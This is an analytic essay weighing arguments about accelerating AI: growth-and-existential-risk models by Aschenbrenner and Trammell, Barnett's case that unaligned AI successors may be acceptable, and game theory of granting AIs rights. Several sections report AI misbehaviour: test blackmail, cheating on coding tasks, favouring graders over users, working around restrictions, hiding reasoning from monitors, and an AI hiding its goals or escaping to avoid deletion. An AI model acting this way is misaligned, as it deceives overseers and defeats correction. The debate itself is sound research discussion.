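Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had already argued in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that such tools would not be enough. No amount of medical research could have produced an MRI scanner in 1925, because the machine needs liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers, which other industries developed later. Penicillin, discovered in 1928, helped few patients until wartime investment made mass production possible in the 1940s. The three researchers expect treatments that extend life past 120 to need whole new industries, and so a much larger economy, built with AI that can do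 most kinds of work. In a comment in March 2026, Barnett added that general AI agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without losing much of the benefit.

The MRI example is a good one, but penicillin partly supports Raveh. Governments that badly wanted the drug got it within a few years, without waiting for the economy to grow many times larger. The argument also implies that the cures that make faster AI attractive would arrive more slowly, since those new industries would take time to build even with AGI.

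Progress in ordinary medicine would lower the risk of dying while waiting for advanced AI. Bostrom gives the example of a world confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. People there could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of death than they would face in ten years at present rates. He models cases like this but does not estimate how likely they are, and he told critics on LessWrong that progress in longevity medicine had so far been slow. Narrow AI could still make a difference without reversing ageing. If it prevented a third of deaths, the break-even point for a year's delay would fall from 0.75 points to 0.5.

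## Can faster growth lower the total risk of extinction?

The simple break-even points for delay assume that nothing else could destroy humanity while it waits for AI. Several years before he joined OpenAI, Aschenbrenner built an economic model without that assumption. He worked on it during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) argues that faster economic growth can raise the risk of catastrophe for a while and still lower the chance that one ever happens. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, issued the paper in 2020. The economist Philip Trammell, who had supervised the work, later rewrote it with Aschenbrenner.

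### Less time in danger

The argument concerns the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose this rate is 0.1% a year during a dangerous period of 200 years, after which the world is safe. The chance of a catastrophe during the period is about 18%. If faster growth shortens the period to 100 years, at the same yearly risk, the chance falls to about 9.5%. If humanity stops halfway and never leaves the dangerous period, a catastrophe is certain eventually, although the average wait is 1,000 years.

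A commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* compared faster growth to running through rain instead of walking. A runner spends less time in the rain. But the commenter also imagined raindrops hanging motionless in the air, and a runner would hit as many of those as a walker. Faster growth helps if the danger comes from living with existing technologies, such as nuclear arsenals, but it may not help if the danger comes from each new discovery.

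### What raises the risk and what lowers it

In the original model, the hazard rate depends on how much people consume and how much they spend on safety:

δₜ = δ̄ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

Here δₜ is the hazard rate at time t, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its general level. C is the world's total consumption, and H is the world's total output of safety goods, which include pollution controls, secure laboratories and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it.

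Aschenbrenner's main simulation sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3. In an economy that produces 95 units of consumption and 5 of safety, doubling both raises the hazard rate by about 7%, because doubling consumption raises the rate slightly more than doubling safety lowers it. But if the economy doubles and produces 140 units of consumption and 60 of safety, consumption rises by almost half and the hazard rate falls by about 45%.

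Richer people have a reason to choose the safer mix, because an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life is worth more when there is more to enjoy in it. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and Aschenbrenner sets it at 1.5. At that setting, someone who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000 would value it at $800,000 if their consumption quadrupled. The value of a year of life rises this way even if people care little about the distant future.

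Early growth therefore raises the risk, and later growth makes people rich enough to spend what is needed on safety to lower it. Aschenbrenner calls this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites health care's growing share of spending and a sharp rise in alternative energy research as some evidence for this. But people can more easily leave preventing extinction to others, because it protects everyone, including those who pay nothing, while health care mostly protects the people who buy it.

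### How much difference does speed make?

Aschenbrenner's simulation starts from a hazard rate of 0.1% a year today, a common benchmark in the economics of climate change, and gives humanity a 19.3% chance of surviving in the long run. He then doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year for 30 years, which speeds up the economy because more people produce more ideas. The chance of survival rises to 20.8%. For hundreds of years, however, the risk would be higher than without the boom, which Aschenbrenner acknowledges makes the prediction hard to test.

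The extra growth also has to last. When he simulates 40 years of faster population growth followed by 40 years of none, the economy ends up on its old path and the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points. Even in this model, a slump followed by a full recovery slightly improves the odds.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, made the hazard rate depend on the level of technology, A, and on x, the share of possible consumption that society actually allows itself:

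δₜ = δ̄ × Aₜ^α × xₜ^β

The exponents α and β measure how strongly the risk responds to A and x. If society gives up some consumption for safety, by spending on it or by banning a dangerous product, x falls below one and the risk falls too. With the same 0.1% risk today, the chance of survival becomes about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would add about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

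The figures of 19% and 65% are too far apart for either to be taken literally. Much of the difference comes from how long the dangerous period lasts. In the 2024 simulation the risk starts to fall after roughly 25 more years, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their parameters partly to produce that date, to make the illustration clear. They prove more generally that if technology follows a fixed path towards safety, moving along it faster lowers the total risk. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that this would be false if the peak of the risk were high enough. Within the model it remains true, because faster growth also shortens the time spent at the peak. It could be false if hurrying made the peak higher.

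### When growth does not help

Safety spending cannot save humanity in the original model if consumption is much more dangerous than safety is protective. Catastrophe is then certain at any rate of growth. Aschenbrenner's condition for this is

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

The right-hand side measures how much new ideas raise output per person for each 1% of population growth. (This α is from the original model's production formula and is unrelated to the α in the 2024 version.) He cites estimates from 0.5 to 2. In his main simulation the left-hand side is 0.33, below that range, so survival is possible. If ε were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the left-hand side would be 0.67, and humanity would be doomed at the low end of those estimates. He had no good data on ε or β, and called this case "surprisingly possible". Survival also requires γ to be above one, as most economic studies find, because otherwise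 people never value safety highly enough.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the link with consumption. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he questioned the idea that humanity is passing through a brief period of unusual danger. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his work, he considered Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for that idea. But the most worrying risks plausibly come from advancing technology, and if so, the original model gives little reason to expect them to fall.

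Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 version survives this criticism because it ties risk directly to technology. It instead assumes that β is greater than α, meaning that whenever technology advances, society can make itself safer than before by spending all the extra output on safety. The assumption is reasonable for dangers that money can reduce, such as pandemics. Whether it holds for superintelligence depends on finding a way to align such a system, and nobody knows what that would cost.

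A society that can afford safety must still choose to spend on it. Both versions assume that a planner balances consumption against safety for the whole world. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in his draft that real spending is unlikely to be so well chosen, because a country that prevents a global catastrophe pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. In his draft, if the share of people working on safety stays fixed and ε is above β, the hazard rate rises without limit.

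Actual policy probably falls well short. Shulman and Thornley, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments do far too little even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. Competition can make matters worse, so a world that gets richer while its AI companies race may not become more careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the danger from AGI depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that shape how developers choose between speed and safety.

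Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example of how faster technological progress can be fatal. The danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while protective policies divide it by (1 + t)² on a fixed schedule. If k is 0.5, the total risk is finite and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology speeds up so that k is 1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI could follow the same pattern if it improves faster than anyone can learn to control it.

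### Risk from the discovery itself

The 2024 version also considers "transition risk", which comes from developing a technology and not from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of technological progress, Ȧ, to the formula:

δₜ = δ̄ × Aₜ^α × Ȧₜ^ζ × xₜ^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed raises the yearly risk. If progress goes twice as fast and safety policy does not change, the yearly risk is multiplied by 2^ζ, but the dangerous period lasts half as long. In the earlier example, 200 years at a yearly risk of 0.1% gave an 18% chance of catastrophe. Doubling the speed lowers that chance to 9.5% if ζ is 0, leaves it at 18% if ζ is 1, and raises it to 33% if ζ is 2.

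A ζ of 1 means that each discovery carries its own fixed risk, no matter when it is made. Speed then makes no difference to the total risk, though stopping permanently before the most dangerous discoveries would lower it. The Stanford economist Chad Jones assumed a ζ of 1 in his models of risky technology, including one about AI. A ζ above 1 is plausible for AI if rushed developers test each system less thoroughly or have less time to learn from the previous one.

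Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous. They show that a good policy response can make acceleration safer even when ζ is above 1, because greater danger leads society to take more precautions. But this result partly depends on one precaution covering many experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against accidents at any number of laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They describe this part of their work as "in no sense a thorough study".

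In their revision of December 2025, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they put the conclusion differently: the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high", and growth faster than that raises the risk. This result is more useful than a general preference for speed, but it does not show whether AI is now advancing too slowly or too quickly.

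### Does the model support faster AI?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite calls to pause AI as one reason to ask whether slower progress is safer. They conclude that people who care only about survival "should often cheer technological advances", and should support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress. But they say this is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. In their model, growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that if the investor Marc Andreessen is right to resist heavy regulation of AI, it is for reasons outside their paper.

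The main result is also about accelerating all technology together. Speeding up AI alone could bring its dangers sooner without speeding up the development of the institutions needed to manage them. Timing is another problem. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter asked why Aschenbrenner's graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think in decades. Another replied that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth might never materialise. If AGI arrives in the next few years, as Aschenbrenner later came to expect, the society that has to manage it will be only slightly richer than today's.

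The model is still useful for estimating how much risk a delay adds. If safe AI would end the other risks to humanity, and those add up to 0.1% a year, a one-year delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. The delay improves humanity's chance of survival if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. The reduction needed to benefit people now alive is much larger, at 0.75 points.

The background risk may be lower still. One defender of the model on the forum used 1% a century as an example, and guessed that most of it came from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. At that rate, a year's delay would lower the total risk if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.01 percentage points. The critic in that exchange thought most of the danger over the next century would come from technologies nobody had built yet. If so, the model's warning against stagnation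 applies mainly to the very long run, and gives little reason to oppose a pause of a few years.

Some readers have drawn bolder conclusions. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, says the paper's insight "dismantles much of the contemporary obsession with technological pause". It treats a pause as permanent stagnation, although it quotes a passage warning that faster growth can increase transition risk. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay subtitled "the solution to AI risk", also applies the paper to AI. It adds that Jones more cautiously concluded that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, though people might accept more risk if AI could lengthen their lives.

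Aschenbrenner has promoted the general idea himself, writing in *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article for Works in Progress, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He kept working on the model after he founded his investment fund, which the 2024 version lists among his affiliations. But his case for an American race does not depend on the model. His willingness to slow down during an intelligence explosion makes most sense if much of the danger lies in the transition to superintelligence.

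## Would AI successors with different values be a catastrophe?

In Aschenbrenner's growth model, nothing of value follows a catastrophe. Barnett thinks AI is an exception, because AIs that replaced humanity would still exist afterwards and might live lives worth living. He set out three claims behind his optimism in April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a forum thread he added to for years. He thinks that developers will probably find AI fairly easy to align, that unaligned AIs would probably not seize power by force, and, most unusually, that their interests matter about as much as human interests.

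Other people hold only some of these views. Belrose and Pope argued that AI is easy to control, which is a reason to expect aligned AI but not to welcome unaligned AI. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote a 2025 essay with Barnett that attacked the case for misalignment but did not defend a future run by unaligned AIs. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable but that failure could be catastrophic.

Expecting unaligned AIs to be peaceful lowers one's estimate of the chance of a violent takeover, but expecting them to build a splendid civilisation afterwards does not. If AI has a 20% chance of turning out unaligned, and unaligned AI has a 25% chance of turning violent, the chance of a violent takeover is 5%, whatever the AIs would go on to build. Barnett would put the 25% much lower, because he expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights and trade with people.

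### Is misalignment unlikely?

Barnett's evidence in 2024 came mostly from GPT-4. After dozens of hours of testing, he thought it was more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of people. It also reasoned sensibly about strange thought experiments that were almost certainly not in its training data, so he doubted it was repeating memorised answers. He admitted that it might understand morality without caring about it, but found this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training had worked.

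His case for getting from GPT-4 to superintelligence relied on the idea that judging work is usually easier than doing it. People could supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to help supervise a smarter one, and so on. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that by this reasoning a chain of models should let GPT-2 supervise GPT-4. The weak-to-strong experiments Aschenbrenner worked on had tried such chains, and Greenblatt pointed out that they helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting which answers people prefer. He thought the method might work if every model in the chain reasoned carefully about what better-informed people would want, but that GPT-4 wasn't good enough to do this.

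In a 2023 essay, Belrose and Pope compared training AI with raising people. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network and rerun it as often as they like. Parents, schools and laws have no such access to a person's brain, yet they still produce mostly decent people. Belrose and Pope also argued that basic human values cannot be very complicated, since nearly everyone in a society understands them, so a model should learn them well before it becomes dangerous.

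*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced creatures who love ice cream. They argue that training will similarly give AIs preferences that nobody can predict and that will almost certainly differ from human ones. They conclude that a powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing such preferences.

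Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network during training, directly changes the network that produces the behaviour. They think it is more like a brain learning from experience. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this case "you do get what you train for".

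In the forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a commenter called nonn answered this by noting that developers can in principle change any number in the network but don't know which numbers to change. Instead, they choose a simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, both short enough to fit in DNA. This also weakens Belrose and Pope's argument, because access is much less useful without understanding. But developers also choose the training examples, which contain far more detail about how to behave than a genome does. The comparison with evolution is therefore too loose to justify the book's near-certainty, but it is still a fair warning that training can produce something nobody intended.

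Yudkowsky and Soares cite real incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, another Claude model regularly cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues respond that such behaviour is rare and, above all, human. They think these cases count against the idea that AIs have alien drives, because people also blackmail, cheat and hate.

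Tristan Katz, another commenter, thought this missed the danger, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could also be a disaster for everyone else. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the essay on the forum, replied that he would worry about any one person or AI with more power than all others combined, but put the chance of this happening within ten years at less than 0.001%. He added that even Elon Musk's fortune of $765 billion equalled only about 0.5% of the value of the world's listed companies. Katz answered that our ancestors were smarter than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until one further gain in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* spread everywhere.

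The three founders expect no such jump. They place AIs on a continuum that also includes Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend some time in this middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, and during that time developers can find and fix their faults. OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of repair, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

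But a middle period helps only if the faults show up during it. An AI that wanted power and understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it could win. Barnett and colleagues compare this suspicion to thinking that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but they argue that nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

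People trust a colleague not to poison them mainly because they know a great deal about colleagues, very few of whom are poisoners. They know much less about what goes on inside AIs, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Developers also train models to seem friendly, so a friendly answer is likely whatever the model's goals. If a sincere model would behave well in 99% of tests and a pretender in 98%, a hundred good answers would raise the odds of sincerity by less than a factor of three. The main disagreement is about how likely pretence was before any testing, and good behaviour in ordinary use does little to settle it.

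This is also a problem for the charge that the book's theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics all predict that weak models will mostly look helpful, so seeing this is little evidence for either theory. As nonn pointed out, some dangerous behaviour might not appear until models are very capable, so the argument for expecting it has to be partly theoretical. That is a reason to take the argument seriously, but a theory that rules out almost nothing in advance does not justify great confidence.

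### What newer models do

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence about what models are trying to do. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions sided more with the grader.

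This partly fits the view of Mechanize's founders, since the models learned only what the training rewarded. But it also shows how that can go wrong, because a grader is a substitute for what people want, and a model that has learned to satisfy graders may ignore people when the two conflict. Barnett and colleagues themselves list "reward hacking", or exploiting flaws in a grader, among the most plausible future risks. The experiment does not show that the models people use have the same tendency, because companies add safety training. It also does not show that a model that pursues high scores would try to take over the world to get them.

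In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The founders expect safety to improve in roughly this way, with developers finding faults while the consequences are still small and then responding to them.

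However, that process depends on people seeing the faults, which is getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. These findings show that models can misbehave in ways nobody intended, and that seeing no sign of plotting is becoming weaker evidence that there is none. None of the findings reveals a hidden plan to seize power.

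### Barnett's moral argument

In a 2023 forum post, Barnett warned against confusing alignment with moral achievement. An aligned AI does what its users want, and people mostly want things for themselves, their families and their friends. He cited 2019 figures in which gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of a median American household's spending. People are many times richer than their ancestors were a few centuries ago but have not become selfless, so he doubted that AI would make them selfless.

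Barnett also drew a comparison with the many people who dislike animal suffering but still eat meat because giving it up would be a sacrifice. He thought it at least somewhat likely that the ability to suffer would make AIs more productive or cheaper to train. People would then have a selfish reason to create AIs that suffer, and perfectly aligned AIs would help them do it.

A few months later, Barnett (2024) objected in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* to applying the argument of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* to AI, because AI, unlike an asteroid, would probably leave a civilisation behind. On the total view, a being's well-being counts equally whatever the being is made of. Someone who wants the universe full of happy lives therefore needs a reason to think that people, or AIs that serve them, would produce more such lives than unaligned AIs would.

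One possible reason to call it a catastrophe is that unaligned AIs would feel nothing. Barnett doubts this because octopuses and people both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice in such different nervous systems, it is probably not a rare accident. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do too. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips might enjoy making them, and Barnett does not think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much nobler than a desire to make paperclips.

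Another possible reason is that people are more likely than AIs to create happy beings on purpose. But few people are utilitarians, and apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, as farmers do. Many people also want to preserve wilderness, which a utilitarian might prefer to cover with data centres full of happy minds. AIs trained on human writing will learn human moral ideas, and some might take them more seriously than people do.

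Barnett concluded that, on the total view, the value of alignment work is unclear and may be roughly neutral. When pressed in the comments, he put the chance that alignment work is harmful on that view above 30%, and perhaps above 40%. He still supports useful alignment work because aligned AI would be much better for people now alive, and he opposes a long pause out of concern for the same people.

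### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano had examined the same question in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He took that possibility more seriously than most of his colleagues but did not conclude that AI development should speed up. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory, researched alignment at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center.

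Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing and aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must produce a future worth at least 90. He guessed that the chance of unaligned AI being good might make up for about a quarter of the value people would lose by failing at alignment. He added that more thought could lower that figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

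Christiano separated two questions that people who sympathize with AI tend to merge. One is whether an AI can suffer, which determines how people should treat it. The other is whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants, which matters much more for the long-term future. A conscious AI could still fill the galaxies with something worthless. Christiano thought comparing AIs to corporations was just as accurate as the optimists' picture of them as humanity's children, and he imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some equivalent of profit. He also warned that developers will be able to design AIs to attract sympathy, so people may sympathize most with the AIs that deserve it least.

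His positive case began with the golden rule. If alignment is very hard, people who insist on it risk extinction, and a considerate civilisation might prefer to make way for a different but decent species. He illustrated this with a deliberately impractical plan. A civilisation simulates the evolution of another intelligent species, checks that its members are kind, and gives them control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world but gain another, which would be better for all of them than a 10% risk of extinction. To stop selfish species from exploiting the arrangement, each civilisation would release only those that would have done the same for others.

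In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett answered the PepsiCo comparison by arguing that even an AI with a goal as arbitrary as PepsiCo's profits could be conscious and enjoy reaching it. He also thought such a goal unlikely in an AI trained largely on human writing. But he and Christiano differ mainly on what to do in practice. Christiano wanted people to build aligned AI if they possibly could, because they could then take their time deciding what should come next. He treated a good successor as a backup plan that needed far more research, whereas Barnett thinks the AI that developers would build by default may be good enough.

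### Would the right values survive?

Some of the disagreement was about what "unaligned" means. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Barnett to define the word, and suspected that his position might amount to saying that alignment had gone pretty well. Barnett answered that he meant an AI that does not share its users' or makers' exact preferences, much as employees do not share their employer's, but is still docile and fits into human culture. He did not mean an AI that developers had never trained to behave well. Barnett is therefore comfortable with unaligned AI partly because he believes ordinary training works. If that training fails badly, the AIs may be much stranger than the ones he defends.

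Shah used a toy model to show why a utilitarian should prefer human control anyway. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and people are split evenly among a thousand of them, one of which is utilitarianism. An AI that serves everyone equally gives utilitarianism a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, so on average it gives utilitarianism a weight of one in a million. For a utilitarian, human control is therefore a thousand times better, even though only one person in a thousand is a utilitarian.

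This result depends on assuming a random draw. If training on human writing has even a 10% chance of passing on the whole human mixture of values, the AI's average weight rises to about one in ten thousand, and human control is only ten times better. Barnett's claim requires human and AI control to be about equally good. For that to be true, either most of what matters must carry over from human writing, or AIs must come to value it independently.

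He argued that AIs might want to create many good experiences. The idea is simple, and people are not especially devoted to it, so he saw no reason to expect AIs to be less devoted. He also pointed out that utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 years ago, and that each new human generation also forms its values anew. Shah answered that he shared much more background with future people than with AIs. He also suspected that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which an AI might lack.

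Greenblatt raised a different objection in the same thread. He expected nearly all the value in the far future to come from people or AIs who set out to create it, because a mind designed to have a good life could contain far more value than one that happened to enjoy its work. A small minority could then matter enormously. If 90% of people spent their wealth competing for the finest land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, the 10% who wanted computing power to create good lives could buy most of it cheaply, since few others would want it.

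Barnett replied that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much happiness as one that makes someone else happy. Greenblatt agreed that selfish happiness counts, but thought selfish beings would create far fewer new happy beings. He guessed that, by his own values, the future would be 5 to 20 times less valuable if other people controlled it, and 20 to 100 times less valuable if unaligned AIs did. On those rough guesses, human control is about four or five times better than control by unaligned AIs, which is a large difference but much smaller than the one between a good future and an empty universe.

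### Would the AIs feel anything?

Shah thought it less likely than Barnett did that AIs have feelings. In an animal, the same brain acts and learns, so the animal can learn from pain while it acts. When developers train an AI, a separate program calculates how well the model did and adjusts the model's internal numbers, and the model never receives the score as an input. Feelings may have evolved to solve a problem that AI developers do not have, in which case the octopus is evidence only about minds that evolved. Shah gave an explanation of this kind about a 20% chance of being right, and called the number very made-up.

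Barnett replied that doubt about consciousness need not favour people, because AIs might feel more than people do or need less energy to run. For example, an AI with a 70% chance of being conscious, and twice a person's well-being for the same resources, would be worth 1.4 times as much as a person on average. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that AIs are not conscious. But it only shows that unaligned AIs could be better, and Shah thought most of Barnett's considerations worked just as well in reverse. For instance, AIs might lack people's anti-utilitarian intuitions, but they might equally lack the utilitarian ones.

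### Can people correct their mistakes?

Greenblatt expected people to change their minds about right and wrong a great deal if they lived for millions of years and became much wiser. How much a household spends on charity today would then be a poor guide to what its descendants will do with a galaxy. He expected thoughtful people, more than AIs, to converge on something he would approve of.

Barnett has little faith in this. He does not believe there are moral facts to discover, and he thinks people in effective altruism tend to think humanity is kinder than its history suggests. In the discussion of his February 2024 post, which asked why so few effective altruists favoured faster AI, he mentioned genocide, slavery and factory farming. Ben Millwood answered that people will probably end factory farming and eventually do enough good to outweigh the past. He thought a typical unaligned AI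 might seize power for some trivial purpose and take no interest in moral questions.

Nobody has to settle this now if people stay in charge. They could study AIs for as long as they like and hand over control later if it seemed right, whereas they probably could not take control back from a superintelligence. Barnett responds that waiting is not neutral, because people now alive will die and a new generation with different values will replace them. He also asks whether people should have delayed the industrial revolution to keep their options open. His reply shows that waiting has drawbacks, but waiting still has the advantage that a later generation can reverse an earlier one's mistakes.

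Greenblatt also noticed that Barnett's low opinion of humanity implies an odd policy. If both people and an ordinary unaligned AI would waste nearly all of the future, a utilitarian should not settle for either. The best plan would be to persuade people to design a successor with better values and hand most resources over to it, which would take care and probably a lot of time.

The total view gives little support to hurrying in any case. In February 2024, Barnett suggested that a utilitarian might favour faster AI because it would produce a larger population sooner. Greenblatt replied, much as Bostrom had argued in 2003, that a year makes almost no difference to the long-run total, so any effect on how well the future goes would matter far more. Barnett answered that attempts to influence values over such long periods may have no lasting effect. If he is right, the decision has to rest on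 the benefits to people in the next few decades, and the argument about successors only removes one objection to speed.

### The people already here

Many people think killing someone is wrong even if a happier being takes their place. One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compared its argument to excusing crimes on utilitarian grounds, and warned effective altruists not to become people who plot the downfall of civilisation.

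Barnett agrees that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone, mainly because of the deaths of people now alive. But he thinks it would not be far worse than what will happen anyway, since without new medicine all of these people will die over the coming decades. This comparison leaves out the years they would lose by dying sooner. Bostrom estimates that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, so in a sudden extinction 8.2 billion people would lose roughly 330 billion years of life in total.

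Barnett attributes much of the remaining objection to "human species preservationism", the wish to preserve the species for its own sake rather than for the sake of any individual. Someone who holds this view might delay a cure for ageing by a century to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even if billions of people died as a result. He rejects the view as prejudice in favour of one's own species. The label does not fit people who object to killing because they care about the individuals who would be killed. They could object just as strongly if people destroyed a civilisation of conscious AIs.

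Barnett also takes the victims into account. He wrote in his April 2024 post that he would probably refuse a cure for ageing if it raised the chance of human extinction by about 40 percentage points. His case for faster AI therefore depends less on what unaligned AIs would do with the universe than on whether they would leave people unharmed.

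## Could law, trade and property rights keep people safe from unaligned AI?

Barnett thinks unaligned AIs would leave people unharmed if they gained more from peace than from violence. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) describes an AI with its own goals that is too weak to take over the world. Its owner can shut it down or retrain it at any time, so it has a reason to hide those goals or try to escape. Safety researchers such as Greenblatt want better controls on such AIs. Barnett would keep some controls, but he would also let the AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI that wanted only paperclips could then earn money and buy them.

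He drew on an argument by Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose these rights to protect people, and their argument does not depend on AIs having feelings.

### A game with two players

Today an AI belongs to the company that made it. If it shares 40% of the company's goals, it is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%, so the company will want to delete or retrain it. If the AI resists, the police and courts will take the company's side. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack first, and people can foresee that too.

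Salib and Goldstein treat people and AIs as two players with the same choices and payoffs. The payoff numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| A player's choice | Payoff if the other side attacks | Payoff if the other side is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Leave the other side alone, without AI rights | 0 | 3,000 |
| Trade, with enforceable contracts | 0 | More than 5,000 |

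If the AI has no rights, people and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

A law against deleting AIs might not help either. Suppose people could still make an AI work for them but had to treat it tolerably. The AI would accept this only if it received more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people would prefer it to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000, so the arrangement must produce more than 4,000 in total. In the model it produces 5,000, the value of a one-sided attack, but if that value were 3,999, no such law could work. AIs might also expect people to repeal the law once repeal looked profitable.

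Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as some computing time in exchange for a vaccine design, but they couldn't enforce a contract not to go to war, since the winner could destroy them. In the model, each trade earns each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack.

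This makes peace look safer than it is. The model assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, and so loses everything it had earned from trade. A real attacker might keep those earnings, and would then compare the 5,000 only with the trade still to come. Future trade may also be worth less to it than present trade. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. At one trade a day, peace is worth more than attacking only if the players discount the future by less than about 20% a year. An AI that expected to stop needing people soon would discount future trade much more steeply.

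Even when both sides would gain most from peace, they face a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman described. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, but if trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant rights early, while AIs are still weak, because giving up the chance to exploit them would be a real sacrifice and so a believable sign of goodwill.

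They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is about people trading with other people, where neither side could do everything better than the other.

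### What if AIs are much stronger?

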